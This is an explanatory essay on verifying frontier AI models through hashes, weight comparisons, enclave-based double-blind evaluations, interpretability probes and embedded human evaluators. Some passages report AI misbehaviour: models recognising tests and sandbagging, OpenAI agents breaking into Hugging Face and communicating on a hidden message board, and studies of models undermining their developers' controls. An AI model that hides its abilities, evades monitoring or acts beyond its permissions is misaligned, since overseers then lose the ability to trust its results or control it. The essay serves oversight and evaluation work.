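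| It has the declared size | Count the weights | Match or no match | Padding and unused weights |
| It descends from a known model | Compare two sets of weights | Related or unrelated | A new model can imitate an old one without sharing its weights |
| It scores below an agreed limit | Run a test in an enclave | Pass or fail | The score depends on the set-up |
| It has a prohibited capability or aim | Read signals inside the running model | Yes or no from each probe | No validated library of signals exists |

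### Is this the declared model?

A hash is a short code that identifies a file's contents. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. Inspectors record the hash of the approved model. Later, trusted software calculates the hash of the file on the developer's computers and reports whether the two match. A model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 400 gigabytes, which a fast computer can hash in a few minutes.

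AMDIS accepts a close match between spectra, but a hash check requires an exact match, which can be too strict. Developers often round a model's weights (quantisation) so that it takes less computing power to run, and the rounded copy has a new hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the copy inside a secure enclave, which publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. Anyone can then confirm that the copy came from the approved file, but the statement doesn't show that the copy behaves the same way.

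A matching file is of little use if the developer runs a different model for its users. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model therefore also runs in an enclave when people use it. The enclave stops if the hash is wrong, and it signs every answer to show which model produced it. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this kind of proof at a workshop. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

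Inspectors could also take a random sample of prompts and answers, rerun the prompts on the approved weights and compare the answers. This needs no special hardware in the developer's data centre, but AI chips don't always produce the same answer when a prompt is rerun. At the workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype meant to overcome this.

Even then, the weights are only part of a product. A company can change what its model does without changing the weights, by giving it new instructions, connecting it to other software or removing a safety filter. If the agreement covers those parts, each needs a hash too.

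### Is it the declared size?

A model file stores its weights in tables, and software can count the weights in each table by multiplying its rows by its columns. A table of 10,000 by 40,000 holds 400 million weights, and 500 such tables hold 200 billion. The software adds up the counts and reports whether the total matches the number the developer declared. This helps check a training log, because a developer that understated the size of its model would also have understated the compute needed to train it.

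A developer could pad the file with weights that do nothing, or hide part of the model in a second file. The software should also run the model using only the declared files and check that each table of weights affects the answers. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would have to declare both the total number of weights and the number active for each token.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil sells secure enclaves, point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that a model's size can itself be highly sensitive. A developer could keep the size secret by committing to it in coded form. The software would then report only that the commitment was correct or that the model was below an agreed size.

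### Does it descend from a known model?

An agreement might limit how much further training a developer can give an existing model, or a company might suspect that a rival has stolen its weights. In either case, someone has to establish whether one model came from another.

Further training usually changes each weight only slightly. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, even if they perform equally well. Software can compare the weights using the same cosine measure that AMDIS uses for spectra. Suppose three weights in the original model are 0.50, −0.30 and 0.80, and the corresponding weights in the suspect model are 0.52, −0.31 and 0.77. The cosine is 0.999, as you would expect after light retraining. For two unrelated models compared over millions of weights, it would normally be close to zero.

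The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, though, so a developer can shuffle them, rearrange their connections to match, and still have a model that gives the same answers. If shuffling puts the suspect's three weights in the order 0.77, 0.52, −0.31, the cosine drops to −0.02. The software can defend against this by pairing the most similar units before it compares them, which takes more computing.

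A comparison of weights would not detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old model's answers and can reproduce much of its behaviour with entirely different weights. The comparison can also wrongly suggest copying, because two companies that adapted the same public model will have similar weights even if neither copied the other. Records of the training data and earlier checkpoints are better evidence of how a model was made, if inspectors can trust them.

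### Does it pass an agreed test?

To learn what a model can do, evaluators give it tasks and grade the answers. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the tasks secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of conflict a "mutual privacy problem". OPCW inspectors don't have it, because a company that knows the spectrum of sarin can't change it.

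Schnabl and colleagues designed an "attestable audit" to keep both the model and the test questions secret. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the program that will grade the answers. The auditor then sends the encrypted test to the enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave otherwise works much as it would for a training log. It publishes a single overall result with the hashes of the model and the test, but not the model or the questions.

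The team built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model with 8 billion weights, and asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The enclave ran on ordinary processors without an AI chip, so the team had to use a copy of the model with rounded weights. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Most of the increase came from running the model without a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost compared with running the model on the same kind of processor without one. The team expected a version on chips with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

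#### The Gemini pilot

Later work suggests that even this estimate was too high. In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its secret models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts. MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, supplied one set of prompts, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied another.

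According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the model ran on a single Nvidia H100. The technical report put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, based on Nvidia's measurements, and found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

The code contained secrets too. Google's program for running the model could reveal how the model works, and the evaluators' grading program could reveal what they were looking for. The pilot's designers split each program into small pieces and let the owner hide some of them. A hidden piece could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could then be confident, without reading all of the code, that it wouldn't leak the prompts.

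The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert, so the evaluators had to accept parts that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's services also signed the statement about what the enclave was running. This is uncomfortably close to letting the host build the inspectors' instrument, although it may be acceptable between organisations that already cooperate.

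The enclave released more than a pass or fail result. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran the MLCommons test, decrypted and graded the results, then gave Google a confidential report. The scores were not published. The published set-up also reveals something about the model's size, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model that fits on one can have at most about 160 billion weights, even at half a byte each, unless part of it is stored elsewhere.

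Despite these weaknesses, the pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the earlier trial used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the 2026 pilot, Google had a proprietary model to protect, though Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and already a year old. The largest models need several terabytes of memory, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says current enclaves are generally not practical for them.

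### How much does a test score mean?

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem into testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and choosing a test that works. Hashes and enclaves help with the first two but not the third, so even a perfectly secure test can give a misleading score.

The results from the attestable audit show how much a model's score depends on the test set-up. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the rounded copy of Llama scored 51.4 per cent. If the grader ignored answers it couldn't read, the score rose to 57.4. The full model scored 58.9 on a graphics chip, and its developer had reported 66.7 with five worked examples in each prompt. If an agreement had set a maximum of 60 per cent, the model would have passed in the first three cases and failed in the last.

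Chance also affects the score. With 500 questions and a score near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. Inspectors could reduce it by asking more questions, but the evaluator would use up its secret questions faster and the run would cost more.

Tools and extra computing time can change the result by more than the wording of a prompt. A model that can run its own code, read the error messages and try again will solve problems that defeat it in a single reply. Suppose it succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

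1 − 0.95^50 = 92 per cent

Someone who can tell which attempt worked, for example because hacking code gets into a computer, needs only one to succeed. A test that allowed a single attempt would make the model look almost harmless. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, an approach that is a poor guide to models that work on a task for hours.

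The parties could make the test repeatable by fixing the prompts, tools and number of attempts in the agreement, but a developer could pass it and then use the model with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system of several agents.

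Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that extra training could reveal abilities that models had concealed, but that it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had concealed nothing, which could lead to false accusations.

These limits affect a "pass" more than a "fail". If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, inspectors know that it can do so. If it doesn't, they know only that it didn't complete the task in this set-up, just as a clean blinded run shows only that the software found no match in its library.

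### Why weights have no mass spectrum

Inspectors would need behavioural tests less if they could look up a capability in the weights. AMDIS can find sarin because everyone else can identify it using one laboratory's spectrum of a pure sample.

A single weight has no fixed meaning. It affects the model's answers only in combination with the others, and its position in the file is partly arbitrary. The number of possible orders for the 1,000 units in a modest layer has 2,568 digits, and a developer could use any of these orders without changing the model's behavior. Weights from separate training runs differ in far more than order, and a new architecture may not have tables of the same shape to compare.

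Model weights also have no equivalent of a chemist's pure sample of one compound. Nobody can train a model that contains only the knowledge of how to grow a virus, because that knowledge depends on language, general biology and the ability to plan. A library of weights could therefore identify a known model or its close relatives, but not a known skill in an unfamiliar model.

### What interpretability can read

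Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Much of it studies activations, the temporary signals that pass between layers as the model processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next, so researchers can compare them with what the model is reading or writing.

A probe is a small program that looks for one pattern in these signals. To build one, researchers run the model on two sets of examples, such as texts about dangerous viruses and texts about something else. They record the activations and find the combination that best separates the two sets. When the model processes a new text, the probe calculates

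score = b + Σ(w × a)

where a is the activation of each unit, and w and b are values chosen during the fitting. If the score is above a threshold, the probe reports that the pattern is present.

This is closer to a library match than anything in the raw weights, and the output could again be a yes or a no. But units mean different things in different models, so researchers generally have to build a new probe for each model. The inspectors would need the developer's secret model just to make the reference data. They would also have to give it the right prompts, because a probe can't detect a pattern that never becomes active.

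Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has shown that probes can run inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a test on eight Nvidia H200 chips with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Small pieces of code copied out the activations as each layer ran. The enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent when this code was running, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use.

Most of the slowdown came from the way the interpretability software worked. Normally, a chip can replay a recorded sequence of instructions without waiting for the main processor. The probing software had to switch replay off, so the chip and the processor had to exchange many more encrypted messages. The percentages leave out the time lost by switching replay off. In one comparison, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 with the probing software and 2.168 once the enclave was added,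 nearly five times the original. An inspector could probably accept that delay for an occasional test.

Releasing raw activations could expose the weights. The core of a typical layer multiplies its incoming signals by a table of weights, so anyone with enough pairs of incoming and outgoing signals could solve for the table. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 suitable pairs would be enough in principle. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the weights and controls how much information leaves the enclave.

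With this kind of access, researchers can detect some topics and internal states, alter a signal to see how the answers change, and find which parts of a model are active for a given prompt. They can't yet produce a complete list of what a model knows, or show that it lacks a particular skill. Identifying a model's aims is harder still, because a signal that appears when a model writes about deceiving people doesn't prove that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

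For now, interpretability is more useful for investigating a model than for judging it. A probe that fires unexpectedly gives an expert a reason to look further. Before putting the same probe on a treaty's target list, the parties would need to know how often it is wrong on previously untested models.

### Letting people in

Unlike a fixed program, a person can follow up a strange result. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

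An investigation that summer had shown that people can find things a target list would be very unlikely to include. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. MINT Research reports that the researchers used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board on which the agents had communicated. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so even people with broad access can face limits that the company sets.

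Confidentiality soon became a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the whole text.

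The companies fear that an evaluator will take what they learn to a competitor. Proposals included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Unlike an enclave, an evaluator can't delete their memory after a test, and a rule against repeating secrets is hard to enforce if they later design models for someone else.

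Independence is also a problem. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

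#### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
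- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. This is far more access than any enclave pilot has offered, and it could help an evaluator find out why a model behaves as it does.

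Apollo's access is still selective. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

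The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of what Altman had promised. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. These critics are right that the evaluators do not have employee-level access.

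One term partly makes up for these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence from the report or declines to confirm what an employee said, readers can at least learn that this affected the conclusions. Users of a blinded test need the same kind of information, because they can't interpret a "pass" without knowing what the software couldn't check.

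### Using software and people together

Software is the better choice when the parties can write down the question in advance. It can check every new version of a model the same way, and its output can be small enough for a rival to accept. It is also less open to bribery or persuasion once both sides have examined it. However, it will miss anything the parties did not specify.

People are better at finding out what should be on the list. They can notice that a test is too easy, ask an engineer why a safeguard failed, or compare two checkpoints that behave differently. But their conclusions are harder to reproduce, and outsiders have to trust their judgement and discretion.

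Human evaluators and software could work together without giving everyone full access. A small team of evaluators could develop a test on site, and an enclave could then run it on each later version. The hashes would show that the model in use was the one the team had examined, so the team wouldn't have to rely on the company's word. If a version failed the test, people could return to investigate. Apollo has suggested a similar compromise for reading a model's reasoning in bulk, in which evaluators work on the developer's machines and can take out only a limited amount of data.

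A language model might eventually do some of the evaluators' work. *Auditor in a box* proposes using an enclave to run a model that both sides trust, which could read private records and answer agreed questions about them. The model could handle questions too vague for a fixed program. However, the developer might write records designed to fool it, and its answers could leak secrets unless they had a strict format.

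For companies under the same government, it seems better to start with people who have broad access, because they can learn what is worth testing and a court can punish a leak. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from January 2028, so such arrangements may soon be required. Rival governments would find it much harder to let each other's experts work inside their AI companies. They could instead start with hashes and a few agreed tests in an enclave, as long as neither side mistook a passing score for proof that the model was safe.
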